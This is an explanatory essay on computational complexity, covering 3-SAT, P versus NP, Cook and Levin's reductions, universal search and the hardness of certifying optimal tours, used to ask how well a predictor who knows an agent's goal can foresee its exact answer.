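# Checking versus finding: how far an agent's goal lets you predict its answer

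## What separates checking a solution from finding one?

The P versus NP problem, the best-known open question in theoretical computer science, is whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. As a rough illustration, anyone can check a finished Sudoku grid in a minute or two by going through its rows, columns and boxes, but filling in a new one may take all evening. Most researchers think some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, though nobody has proved it. The gap also matters for prediction, because someone who knows exactly what an agent is trying to achieve may recognise a successful answer on sight and still have no idea which answer the agent will produce.

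### A formula small enough to solve by hand

The standard example comes from logic. Take four variables, w, x, y and z, each of them either true or false, and look for values that meet all seven of these conditions at once:

1. w or y or z
2. not-x or y or not-z
3. w or x or not-z
4. w or not-y or z
5. not-w or x or y
6. not-w or not-x or z
7. not-w or not-y or not-z

A condition holds when at least one of its three parts is true, and "not-x" is true when x is false. Computer scientists call this kind of puzzle 3-SAT ("SAT" for satisfiability). The list of seven conditions is an *instance*, meaning one specific problem of this kind. A choice of true or false for every variable is an *assignment*, and an assignment that meets all the conditions is a *solution*.

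A *checker* is a procedure that takes an instance and a proposed answer and reports whether the answer is a solution. The assignment in which every variable is true satisfies conditions 1 to 6, but condition 7 needs w, y or z to be false, so the checker rejects it. The assignment with w true, x false, y true and z false is a solution. Conditions 1, 3 and 4 hold because w is true, 2 and 6 because x is false, 5 because y is true, and 7 because z is false. With seven conditions of three parts each, the checker never needs more than 21 look-ups.

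Finding a solution without a proposed answer takes more work. Four variables allow 16 assignments, and one could try them all, but it is less work to guess one value and reason from it. Suppose w is false. Conditions 5, 6 and 7 then hold whatever the other values are, while conditions 1 and 4 reduce to "y or z" and "not-y or z". Since y cannot be both true and false, z must be true. Condition 3 then forces x to be true, and condition 2 forces y to be true. This gives another solution after a single guess. (These two are the only solutions.) Both methods count as *search*, which here means any computation that produces a solution, whether or not it goes through the candidates one by one.

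### The same puzzle with 300 variables

Now suppose the instance has 300 variables and 1,275 conditions. The checker needs at most 3,825 look-ups, which a phone can do in a tiny fraction of a second. There are 2^300 possible assignments, or about 2 × 10^90. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 2 × 10^72 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Faster hardware helps little, because each extra variable doubles the number of candidates to search. In their textbook chapter *NP-complete problems*, Dasgupta, Papadimitriou and Vazirani calculate that an hour of such a search could handle 25 variables on the computers of 1975 and 38 on those of 1995.

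Good solvers do far better than trying all 2^300 assignments because, as in the small example, one guess plus some reasoning rules out huge numbers of candidates together. The number of candidates is also a poor guide to difficulty. If every condition has two parts instead of three, there are still 2^300 assignments, but a known method finds a solution, or shows that none exists, in time proportional to the length of the formula. The relevant measure is the *search time*, the running time of the fastest method that solves every instance of a given size.

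Nobody knows how much time a search for a 3-SAT solution must take. According to Dasgupta, Papadimitriou and Vazirani, the fastest known methods still take exponential time on their worst inputs, meaning time that multiplies by some fixed factor with each added variable. Typical inputs can be much easier. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), grants that SAT solvers may work fine on the problems people care about, even if some instances are hopeless. But typical inputs are not always easy. The program Concorde, one of the great successes of practical optimization, finds the shortest tour through a set of cities. David Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, reports that its median running time still seems to grow exponentially in the square root of the number of cities, even when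 the cities are random points in a square.

### Polynomial time, P and NP

Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that on inputs of length n, it never takes more steps than a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 300, n³ is 27 million. The definition is crude, since a method that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but useless. It does, however, separate the checker for 3-SAT from exhaustive search by a wide margin.

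*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method answers correctly in polynomial time on every instance. "Does this formula have a solution?" is in P when each condition has two parts. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. A *certificate* is extra information that lets a checker confirm a claim quickly. For 3-SAT, a satisfying assignment is a certificate that the formula has a solution, because a checker can quickly confirm that it meets every condition. The definition of NP doesn't require certificates for no answers, and nobody knows of a type of short certificate that would work for every formula without a solution.

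NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time" rather than "not polynomial". The name refers to an imaginary machine that is allowed to guess as it goes. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can work out the answer by itself can ignore the certificate. Whether NP also contains problems outside P is an open question.

### One fast method for thousands of problems

Much of the interest in 3-SAT comes from the discovery in the early 1970s that a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. This follows from *reductions*, which are fast translations of instances of one problem into instances of another.

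Stephen Cook's 1971 paper *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* showed how to translate any problem in NP into a question about a logical formula. The formula describes a run of the problem's checker on a Turing machine, a bare model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It has a variable for each possible fact about the run, such as that square 5 holds a 1 at step 9, or that the head is over square 6 at step 10. Its conditions require that each square holds exactly one symbol at each step, that the tape starts out with the instance on it, that every step follows from the previous one by the machine's rules, and that the machine accepts at some point. The conditions don't fix the contents of the part of the tape that holds the certificate.

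An assignment that meets all these conditions amounts to a complete record of a successful check, certificate included. So the formula has a solution exactly when the original instance does. The checker stops after polynomially many steps, which keeps the formula to polynomial length. (Cook's own machine guesses as it runs instead of reading a certificate, which comes to the same thing.)

Any condition with more than three parts can be split into conditions with three. For example, "w or x or y or z" becomes the pair "w or x or p" and "not-p or y or z", where p is a new variable. If w or x is true, setting p to false makes both hold. If y or z is true, setting p to true makes both hold. If all four are false, no value of p makes both hold. Repeating this step reduces longer conditions to three parts.

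A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete by Cook's construction. It is then much easier to prove that another problem in NP is NP-complete, because it is enough to translate 3-SAT into it.

Cook gave an example similar to one in Fortnow's post, which is to find 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Graph theorists call such a group a clique. To turn the seven-condition formula into a clique problem, draw a dot for each part of each condition, 21 dots in all. Join two dots if they come from different conditions and do not contradict each other, as w and not-w would. Any seven dots that are all joined to one another represent one part from each condition, and making those seven parts true solves the formula. For the large formula, the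 drawing has 3,825 dots and the clique has 1,275 members. A fast method for finding cliques would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

Richard Karp (1972) proved in *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems* that either all of a long list of classic routing, packing, covering and scheduling problems have polynomial-time methods or none does. Johnson counts 19 problems that were new in that paper, including packing a knapsack and finding a circuit through every point of a network. Fortnow estimates that tens of thousands of problems are now known to be equivalent in this way. The name for them, "NP-complete", came slightly later, from a poll that the computer scientist Donald Knuth held among his colleagues. It was a write-in candidate that beat Knuth's own suggestions of "Herculean", "formidable" and "arduous".

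Leonid Levin, working in Moscow, had reached much the same results by 1971 without knowing of Cook's. He published them in 1973 in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, a two-page paper with no proofs. ("Sequential search" is a poor translation of the Russian *perebor*, which is closer to "exhaustive search.") Boris Trakhtenbrot (1984), who heard Levin lecture on the results in Novosibirsk in April 1972, recalled that the audience knew at once that something important was happening.

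Neither Cook nor Levin proved that any of these problems is hard. Cook said he had no lower bound on the time his formula problem requires, and Levin remarked that no one had proved that finding a mathematical proof takes longer than verifying it. They did show that the problems are linked, so decades of failure to find a fast method for any one of them are evidence that the others are hard too.

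### Answering "yes" and producing a solution

P and NP consist of yes-or-no problems, but knowing that a solution exists is different from having one. Levin's main definition is of a search problem, which is to find, for a given x, a y that passes a fast test. He called the separate problem of deciding whether such a y exists a "quasi-search" problem.

In theory, deciding whether a solution exists is close to finding one, because a machine that only answers yes or no to "does this formula have a solution?" can be used to find the solution. Given the seven conditions above, it answers yes. If we set w to true and ask about what remains, it answers yes again. If we also set x to true, it answers no, so x must be false. With w true and x false, it answers yes when we set y to true, then no when we also set z to true, so z is false. These five questions produce the solution w true, x false, y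 true, z false. A formula with 300 variables takes 301 questions. A fast method for deciding would thus give a fast method for finding, and the converse holds because finding a solution shows that one exists. Oded Goldreich (2008), in *P, NP, and NP-Completeness*, accordingly treats "is finding harder than checking?" and "is proving harder than verifying?" as equivalent forms of one question.

That equivalence is between whole problems, so it doesn't make knowing that one formula has a solution equivalent to finding that solution. The 301 answers concern 301 different formulas, and knowing that the original formula has a solution gives you only one of them. Factoring whole numbers is a more familiar example. Since 2002 mathematicians have had a polynomial-time method for telling whether a number is prime, so a computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number has a factor other than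 1 and itself. No one has published a polynomial-time method for finding that factor on an ordinary computer.

The mathematician John Nash had described something similar by 1955 in letters to the US National Security Agency, which became public only in 2012. As Johnson recounts, Nash pointed out that a handful of messages and their encrypted versions usually contain enough information to determine the key, but that finding the key may still be very hard.

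A predictor of an agent's answer is in much the same position. Suppose a planner at a delivery firm has to send a van from the depot to 20 addresses and back, in no more than 150 kilometres. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders in which to visit the addresses. Checking a proposed route means ticking off the addresses and adding up 21 distances. (Finding one is well within a laptop's powers at this size, because a method that reuses the best partial routes needs only around a billion steps. At larger sizes the steps multiply, and every method that anyone has proved to work on all maps eventually becomes too slow.)

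A colleague in the loading bay has the same map and knows about the 150-kilometre limit, but has never seen how the planner works out the routes. She is a *goal-based predictor*, someone who knows the instance and the agent's goal but not the agent's method. If the planner is competent and a short enough route exists, she can confidently predict that the van will call at every address and cover at most 150 kilometres. She can also check whether a given route meets those conditions. But the conditions apply to the whole route, and by themselves they don't tell her which street the van will turn into first.

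The planner here has a *satisfying goal*, which any answer that passes the checker meets. If the firm had insisted on the shortest possible route, the planner would have an *optimizing goal*, which an answer meets only if no other answer is better, and then even checking an answer might take a lot of computation.

If a predictor knows an agent's goal but not its method, how much of the agent's answer can it work out? Must it search about as hard as the best solver would, or can it get from the goal to the answer with less computation?

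## Why does knowing an agent's goal not give its answer without a search?

The colleague in the loading bay cannot name the planner's route without, in effect, doing the planner's job. The planner always produces a route that meets the firm's conditions, so if the colleague could always name that route in advance, she would be finding a suitable route for every map. Her method of prediction would therefore also be a method for finding routes, and it couldn't be faster than the fastest one.

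### The argument as a theorem

Suppose an agent returns a solution for every instance in some family, such as all the 3-SAT formulas that have a solution, and a fast checker can tell whether an answer is a solution. A predictor is *perfect* if, given any instance in the family and the checker, it names exactly the answer that the agent will return. On the worst instance of a given size, a perfect predictor takes at least the search time for that size.

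The agent's answer to any instance passes the checker, and the predictor gives the same answer, so the predictor also solves every instance in the family. The search time is the running time of the fastest method that solves the family, so the predictor can't take less time than that.

The proof applies however the predictor works, even if it spots a pattern linking instances to answers instead of searching. If a pattern leads quickly from formulas to solutions, then 3-SAT has a fast solver and its search time is short. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), stresses how strange such a method could be. His example, from a colleague, is a made-up test for whether a network contains a clique, a group in which everyone is friends. It compares certain numbers computed from the whole network (its eigenvalues) and never looks for the group itself. The test doesn't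 work, but nobody knows how to rule out every method of that sort, and the search time covers all of them.

The proof's lower limit applies even if the predictor has watched the planner for years or has a copy of its program. It fails only if she gets help that already contains work on the specific instance, such as the planner's notes for today's map.

An agent's competence affects how hard its answer is to predict. A planner who always hands in a blank sheet is very easy to predict. If the agent solves only some instances, a predictor needs to solve only those, and they may be the easy ones.

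Writers on artificial intelligence use a looser form of this argument. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, applies it to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. In the same example, an observer can be confident that Deep Blue will win without knowing its next move. The chess version gives no running times, but it also relies on the fact that a correct prediction of a good answer is itself a good answer.

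### Predicting only the first choice

For 3-SAT, predicting only whether the agent will set the first variable to true does not take much less computation than predicting its whole assignment.

Suppose a predictor can always tell which value the agent will give to the first variable of a formula. The agent always returns a solution, so some solution has that value. The forecasts can therefore replace the answers of the yes-or-no machine described earlier. We fix the first variable at the predicted value, ask the predictor for the agent's first choice on the shorter formula that remains, and repeat until every variable has a value. For the large formula, 300 forecasts give a complete solution.

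If every forecast took less than, say, a thousandth of the search time, 300 of them would solve the formula faster than the fastest solver can, which is impossible. This argument requires the agent to be competent on the shorter formulas too. The solution built this way may differ from the one the agent would give to the original formula, but it is still a solution. So in the worst case, forecasting even one true-or-false choice takes a sizeable fraction of the time needed to find the whole answer.

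### A predictor that can run the agent's program

Arbital's claim that people can't predict Deep Blue's moves applies only to people without a machine's help. In a comment under the entry, a reader asks why one couldn't work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle one could, which puts an upper limit on the computation needed for prediction. Anyone who has the agent's program, the problem instance and any random numbers the program draws can run the program and read off the answer.

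Simulating someone else's program takes more steps than running it directly. A *universal machine* reads the text of any other machine and imitates it. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Diagonalization*, a draft chapter of their textbook on complexity theory, state that the overhead is at most a logarithmic factor, so imitating T steps takes at most about T log T steps, times a constant that depends on the machine imitated. For a calculation of a trillion steps, the logarithm is about 40.

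A cleverer forecaster could skip most of the steps for some programs, but not for programs in general. The proof resembles the liar paradox. Suppose a forecaster could take any program, any input and a number T, and report what the program would output within T steps, always using fewer than T/2 steps itself. Then we could write a program, Contrary, that reads the text of a program and uses the forecaster to predict what that program will output within T steps when given its own text as input. Contrary outputs 1 if the forecast is 0, and 0 otherwise. Let T be the square of the length of the text. For long texts, the rest of Contrary's work takes far fewer than T/2 steps, so it finishes within T steps. If we pad Contrary's own text until it is long enough and give it that text as input, its output will differ from the forecast, so no such forecaster can exist.

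When Contrary runs on its own text, padded with blanks if the text is too short, it outputs 1 if the forecast is 0 and 0 if the forecast is 1. Either way, the forecaster is wrong about a program that finished in time, so no such forecaster exists.

Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) used this idea to prove a general result, the *time hierarchy theorem*, in *On the computational complexity of algorithms*. In its modern form, the theorem says that if g(n) grows faster than f(n) log f(n), some yes-or-no problem can be solved within a constant times g(n) steps but not within any constant times f(n) steps. For instance, n(log n)² steps are enough for some problems that no method solves in a constant times n steps. Bun (2023), in the lecture notes *Hierarchy Theorems, Padding, Ladner's Theorem*, attributes the extra logarithm to the overhead of the universal machine, which the standard proof uses to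 imitate another program and then reverse its answer.

The theorem also requires time limits that a machine can compute within the limit itself, as it can for ordinary limits such as n². Without this condition the theorem is false. Bun cites a result of Borodin and Trakhtenbrot that, for some bizarre limit f, any problem decidable in 2^f(n) steps is also decidable in f(n) steps.

So imitation is close to the best general method for forecasting arbitrary programs. But an agent that solves formulas isn't an arbitrary program, and a predictor built for that agent alone may do better. The fastest perfect predictor takes at least as long as the fastest solver, because it is itself a solver. It takes at most as long as the agent, because running the agent's program in advance predicts its answer perfectly. When the agent is the fastest solver, predicting its answer therefore takes exactly as long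 as producing it.

### When the agent wastes time

The limits can be far apart. Suppose an agent solves a formula and then counts to a trillion before announcing the solution. A predictor who knows this can skip the counting.

A search can also include wasted steps. Suppose an agent tries assignments in dictionary order, with false before true, and returns the first that passes the checker. On the seven-condition formula, it rejects seven assignments and stops at the eighth, which has w false and the other three variables true. A predictor who knows the order can infer that any solution with w false comes before any solution with w true. She assumes w is false, deduces the other three values as before, and has the agent's answer after one guess.

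On large instances, a predictor can do far less computation than the agent. Suppose the same agent gets a formula with 300 variables whose conditions have only two parts each, a type for which a fast method exists. The agent may still need longer than the age of the universe to reach its first solution. The predictor can use the fast method to settle the variables one at a time, choosing false whenever some solution allows it. After using the method at most 300 times, she has the assignment the agent would eventually reach.

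A predictor can safely skip the agent's seemingly wasted work when a problem instance has only one solution, because every solver must reach the same answer. If there are several solutions, that work may determine which one the agent returns, so a predictor who skips it may name the wrong one.

Finding such a shortcut doesn't always require human insight. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a procedure that takes a program and looks for a faster one with the same outputs. It spends a tenth of its time listing formal proofs and looking for any that show another program always gives the same answers as the original within a stated time limit. It spends another tenth computing these time limits for the given input, and the remaining four-fifths running whichever program currently has the smallest limit.

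Hutter proves that the whole procedure takes at most five times as long as the time limit of any such faster program, plus a large multiple of the time needed to calculate that limit, plus a constant. The constant doesn't grow with the instance, but it doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof, so for a proof of 1,000 bits it exceeds 10^300 steps. A predictor with the wasteful agent's program would therefore come close to the speed of the fastest provable shortcut, but only on instances so large that the constant no longer matters.

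### Predictors that are sometimes wrong

No real predictor is perfect. Whether a modest success rate takes much less computation than a perfect one depends on what the rate is measured over.

Suppose first that the predictor uses random numbers, and that on every instance each attempt independently has the same chance p of naming the agent's answer. Even if p is small, running the predictor until an output passes the check gives a reliable solver. The chance that k attempts all fail is at most (1 − p)^k, which is less than e^(−pk), so about (1/p) ln(1/δ) attempts are enough to reduce that chance to δ. With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 × 4.6, or about 4,600 attempts.

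For the formula with 300 variables, checking all 4,600 outputs takes fewer than 18 million look-ups, which is nothing much for a phone. So a predictor that is right once in a thousand tries gives a solver that fails at most once in a hundred tries and costs about 4,600 times as much as one attempt. If the fastest solver with that failure rate needs 10^60 steps, each attempt must cost at least about 2 × 10^56. Accepting a success rate of one in a thousand has saved the predictor very little. (Blind guessing is extremely cheap per attempt, but for a formula with a single solution its p is 1/2^300, and the number of attempts grows to match.)

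Repetition doesn't help a predictor that uses no random numbers. Suppose it names the agent's answer on one formula in a thousand and a wrong answer on the others. If we ask it about the same formula 4,600 times, it gives the same output every time. The formulas it gets right may all be easy, so we can't conclude anything about the hard ones.

The same loophole applies to a predictor with an excellent record. In a collection where 999 of every 1,000 formulas have two-part conditions and the last has three-part conditions, a predictor could be right 99.9% of the time (assuming one solution per formula) by using the fast method on the two-part formulas and giving up on the hard three-part ones. The theorem doesn't imply that this predictor needs more computation than the easy cases require. An accuracy figure therefore supports a conclusion about search only if it holds for each instance, or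 at least for the hard ones.

For a few problems, repetition does help a deterministic predictor, because a solver can turn one instance into another. Suppose the solver needs an x for which 2^x leaves remainder 9 on division by 11. It picks a number at random, say 7. Since 2^7 leaves remainder 7, it multiplies 9 by 7 to get 63, which leaves remainder 8, and gives the predictor 8 instead of 9. The answer is 3, because 2^3 = 8, and subtracting the 7 gives −4. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every ten steps, so −4 is equivalent to 6, and 2^6 = 64 does leave remainder 9.

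The random number makes every disguised instance equally likely. In the real version, where the numbers have hundreds of digits, a predictor that is right on one instance in a thousand has that same chance on each new disguise, so 4,600 disguises are almost always enough for it to be right at least once. Nobody knows of a disguise of this kind for 3-SAT.

### Boxes with no clues

The lower limit so far is only as high as the search time, which nobody knows for 3-SAT. The search time is known in one setting, where a prize sits in one of N closed boxes, chosen at random. The agent's goal is to name the box with the prize, and it opens boxes until it finds the prize. The predictor knows this goal and that the agent always succeeds, and may open q boxes before predicting which box the agent will name.

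Her chance of being right is at most (q + 1)/N. With probability q/N, the prize is in one of the q boxes she opens. Otherwise, it is equally likely to be in any of the N − q closed boxes, so naming one of them is right with probability 1/(N − q). This second case has probability (N − q)/N, so it adds 1/N to her chance, for a total of (q + 1)/N. Opening the boxes in random order doesn't help, since every order gives the same chance.

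With a million boxes and 1,000 looks, she is right about once in a thousand times. To be right half the time, she must open 499,999 boxes. Unlimited thinking time between looks doesn't help, because she can't work out what is in an unopened box by thinking. A copy of the agent's program doesn't help either. She may know that the agent opens the boxes from left to right, but the box it names still depends on where the prize is.

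Arora and Barak use a similar argument in their account of a theorem by Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay. Their version replaces the boxes with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that holds a secret list of strings of 0s and 1s and reports in one step whether a given string is on it. The problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of length n. If it does, that string is an easily checked certificate.

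The proof builds the list to defeat every fast machine in turn. It runs a machine for 2^n/10 steps and answers "no" each time the machine queries whether a string of length n is on the list. If the machine outputs that the list has such a string, the proof adds none. If it outputs that the list has none, the proof adds a string of length n that the machine never queried. At least nine-tenths of the strings of that length are available, since the machine had time for at most 2^n/10 queries. Levin notes in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, the text of a 2021 talk, that Michael Dekhtiar, a student of Trakhtenbrot, had published a proof of this kind as early as 1969.

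Unlike a closed box, a formula has conditions that a predictor can inspect, and in the small example assuming one value settled the other three. Baker, Gill and Solovay found an oracle with which every problem that is quick to check is quick to solve, so an argument that treats the instance as a black box can't show that 3-SAT is hard. The boxes show what a predictor faces when she has only the goal and the instance offers no structure to exploit. Real instances lie between that extreme and the two-part formulas, whose structure makes the answer easy to find.

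### A solver that needs only the checker

The goal-based predictor doesn't have the agent's program, but in a limited sense this doesn't leave her far worse off than someone who does, because she doesn't first have to invent a method as good as the agent's. Levin's two-page 1973 paper ends with a theorem, again without proof, that every search problem has a method that is the fastest possible up to a constant factor and a small added term. This method uses only the checker.

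The procedure tries all programs at once. A simple version, which Hutter describes, numbers every possible program and runs them one step at a time in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3 and so on. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 every fourth and program 3 every eighth. Whenever a program outputs something, the checker tests it, and the procedure stops at the first output that passes. Most of the programs are nonsense, but a wrong output only adds the time needed to check it. If the agent's program is number k, the procedure finishes within about 2^k times the total time needed to run that program and check its answer.

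A better schedule gives shorter programs more time. Chedid (2017) describes it in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*. The search runs in rounds, and in a round with a budget of t steps, a program of l bits gets t/2^l of them. If no program begins with the complete text of another, these shares add up to at most t. When a round ends without a solution, the search starts again with twice the budget.

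Suppose the agent's program has l bits and needs T steps, including the check. It gets enough time in the first round whose budget reaches 2^l × T. The budgets double, so all the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, and the total is at most a few times 2^l × T. The factor 2^l depends on the agent's program but not on the instance. (Hutter notes that the simple schedule does nearly as well on large instances, because one of the programs on its list is the better schedule.)

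The procedure finds a solution, but not necessarily the agent's. When an instance has only one solution, the two are the same, so the procedure predicts the agent's answer perfectly from the goal alone. It needs at most a constant factor more computation than the fastest agent that solves the instances, and that factor does not grow with the size of the instances.

The definition of search time refers to the fastest method, but some problems don't have one. Hutter recalls a theorem of Manuel Blum that for some problems, every program can be replaced by a much faster one. Levin's result limits this for problems with a fast checker, because no program for them can beat universal search by more than a constant factor.

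The problem with Levin's guarantee is its constant factor of 2^l, where l is the solver's length in bits. For a 20-bit program, the factor is about a million. For a one-kilobyte program, which is small for a useful solver, it is 2^8000, or about 10^2408. The formula with 300 variables has only about 10^90 assignments, so for any solver longer than about 37 bytes, the guarantee on that formula is no better than trying every assignment. The guarantee helps only on instances so large that the agent's speedup over brute force exceeds 2^l.

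Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asked whether universal search's slowdown factor could grow polynomially in the program length l instead of doubling with each bit. It can't unless P equals NP. For any 3-SAT formula with a solution, there is a program only slightly longer than the solution that prints it almost instantly. A universal search with a polynomial factor would take at most polynomially longer than this program on every such formula, and so would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

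That leaves open how large the factor has to be for the programs people care about. In the 2021 talk, Levin said he doubts it must be enormous. He argued that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and can still prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must contain some fairly efficient general way of guessing. He offered this as a feeling, and posed the formal question of whether every method for a universal search problem can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of instances.

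*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) takes up Ray Solomonoff's older idea that experience with earlier problems shortens the search, because a solver can build new programs out of parts it already has. Each bit this saves in describing the program halves the search time.

The optimal search nearly went unpublished. According to Levin's talk, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, whose seminar had prompted many of these questions, found it too abstract and preferred the discovery that all search problems reduce to a few. Levin then ran into trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends advised him to publish everything while he still could. Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the optimal search.

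### One instance is different

The theorem applies to families of instances and implies nothing about any single instance, because the answer to a single instance could simply be stored. For example, if an agent is given one formula with 300 variables, a predictor can store the agent's answer in 300 bits and output it in less time than it takes to read the formula. So the theorem doesn't show that predicting today's route for the van takes a lot of computation, only that no method is both fast and right for every map, if finding routes is indeed hard in general.

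There are more than 10^6,000 different formulas with 300 variables and 1,275 conditions, so no table of stored answers could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Someone or something also has to find each answer before it goes into the table, so storing answers only moves the search to an earlier date. This is also one way a language model might come to name solutions that it doesn't have time to find.

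Levin has nevertheless proposed a way to measure the difficulty of a single instance. Each program that produces a solution from the instance gets a score, which is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, including the check. The lowest score is the instance's difficulty, d, and universal search takes about 2^d steps. A program that stores the answer to the 300-variable formula scores a little over 300, almost all of it from the program's length. A general solver of 100 bits that took 2^60 steps would score 160, so the formula's difficulty would be at most 160. Levin's own example is the difficulty of finding a short proof of Fermat's theorem, as opposed to proofs of theorems in general.

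The measure depends on the language the programs are written in. Changing the language shifts each score by at most a fixed number of bits, plus a small allowance for the work of translation. This hardly matters as the instances grow, but it can be decisive for a single short answer, because a language could have that answer built in as one command.

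## When can the agent's answer be checked cheaply, and when can it not?

Universal search stops when an output passes the checker, so the checker must be fast. The colleague in the loading bay can check a route quickly if the firm only wants one of at most 150 kilometres. Now suppose the firm wants the shortest route, and the planner hands in one of 143 kilometres. The colleague can still tick off the addresses and add up the 21 distances, but she doesn't know whether another order of the same addresses would be shorter.

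A route's own length determines whether it meets the 150-kilometre limit, which is a satisfying goal. Whether it is the shortest route, an optimizing goal, depends on the lengths of all 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders.

Always predicting the planner's shortest route still requires finding shortest routes, even when there is no quick way to check that a route is shortest. Repeated attempts also still work, because route lengths are easy to compare. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of naming a shortest route, the best of 4,600 attempts is a shortest route about 99% of the time. But there is no quick way to tell whether the best route found is a shortest one, so universal search has no test for when to stop.

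### One yes and one no

If distances come in whole metres, finding the shortest route takes only slightly more work than meeting a limit. Suppose the colleague has a method that finds a route within any given limit or reports that there is none. She can start with a limit of 75 kilometres and keep halving the range that remains. After at most 18 tries, she knows the shortest length, say 142,310 metres. Anyone can confirm that a route of this length exists by adding up its legs, but she has only her trust in the method to support the claim that no shorter route exists.

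Claims of this second kind belong to *coNP*, the class of yes-or-no problems whose no answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is this the shortest route?" is in coNP because a shorter route is a certificate for no. "Does this formula have no solution?" is also in coNP, because a solution is a certificate for no. Every problem in coNP is a problem in NP with the yes and no answers swapped. A problem is *coNP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in coNP.

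Nobody knows whether NP and coNP are the same class. If they were, every formula without a solution would have a short certificate that it has none, and every shortest route would have a short certificate that no route is shorter. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ.

Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that deciding whether a given tour can be shortened is NP-complete. Deciding whether a given tour is the shortest is therefore coNP-hard. Their proof starts from the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town once, when only some pairs of towns are joined by a direct road. They first show that this problem stays NP-complete even when given a one-way trip through every town, with no direct road between its two ends.

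We can give every pair of towns a distance, 1 if a road joins them and 2 if not. Suppose there are five towns, A to E, with roads AB, BC, CD, DE, AC and BE. The one-way trip A, B, C, D, E closes into a tour of length 6, because no road joins E to A. Any shorter tour must have length 5, with a road for every leg, as in A, B, E, D, C and back to A. With n towns, the first tour has length n + 1 and any shorter one has length n. So if we could quickly tell whether the first tour is the shortest, we could quickly tell whether the network has a round trip.

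The same construction shows that even a single leg is hard to confirm. The leg from E to A appears in a shortest tour exactly when the network has no round trip, so Papadimitriou and Steiglitz conclude that it is NP-hard to tell whether a given leg is missing from every shortest tour. A predictor who wants to confirm only that the van's shortest route can include the High Street therefore still faces a hard problem.

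Settling for a rough answer does not help in general either. If the missing roads get a distance much larger than 2, the closed tour is either the shortest or, say, more than 50% too long, and telling these cases apart is as hard as before. Those distances are unrealistic, though, because they make a direct leg much longer than a detour. When no detour is shorter than the direct leg, polynomial-time methods can guarantee a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest, as Papadimitriou and Steiglitz point out. If such a method gives the colleague a tour of 180 kilometres, she knows that the shortest is at least 120, so the planner's 143 is at most about 19% too long.

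### Fourteen months in Sweden

These results concern the worst case. People have proved tours optimal for particular maps, but this can take a lot of computation. According to the University of Waterloo's *Sweden Computation Log*, the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden on 18 March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units, or about 72,500 kilometres. The proof that no tour is shorter was finished on 20 May 2004 and took the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single processor of the time.

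Finding a good tour of Sweden took far less computing time than proving that a tour was the shortest possible. In August 2001, after about five and a half days on one older processor, the team already had a tour only 86 units longer than the eventual optimum, an excess of about 0.01%. In 3-SAT, by contrast, the hard part is finding a solution.

The researchers did this by raising a *lower bound*, a length that no tour can beat. By June 2003 it had reached 855,528, so Helsgaun's tour was at most 69 units longer than the shortest possible one. According to the University of Waterloo, raising the bound by the last two units (some 170 metres), from 855,595 to 855,597, took about eight years of computation, and the team wouldn't have attempted it without already knowing the tour. The search for an answer therefore helped with the proof by giving the researchers a target at which they could stop.

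### Cheap proofs that nothing is better

Linear programming can establish a lower bound on the length of a tour of 24,978 cities without examining every tour. A problem with two variables shows how.

Suppose the van carries bottled water and pasta. It can take at most 4 tonnes and 6 cubic metres. A tonne of water fills 1 cubic metre and earns £30, while a tonne of pasta fills 3 cubic metres and earns £50. With x tonnes of water and y of pasta, the firm wants to make 30x + 50y as large as possible, given that x and y are not negative and

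- x + y ≤ 4 (weight)
- x + 3y ≤ 6 (volume)

This is a *linear programme*, a problem in which the total and every limited quantity are weighted sums of variables that can be fractions. The planner proposes 3 tonnes of water and 1 of pasta. The load weighs 4 tonnes, fills 6 cubic metres and earns £140. We want to check whether any other load within the limits would earn more.

The colleague can settle this without looking at any other load. She multiplies the weight limit by 20 and the volume limit by 10 and adds them:

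20(x + y) + 10(x + 3y) = 30x + 50y

The right-hand side equals what the firm earns, and the left-hand side is at most 20 × 4 + 10 × 6 = 140. So no load that fits can earn more than £140, and the numbers 20 and 10 are all we need to certify that the planner's load is optimal.

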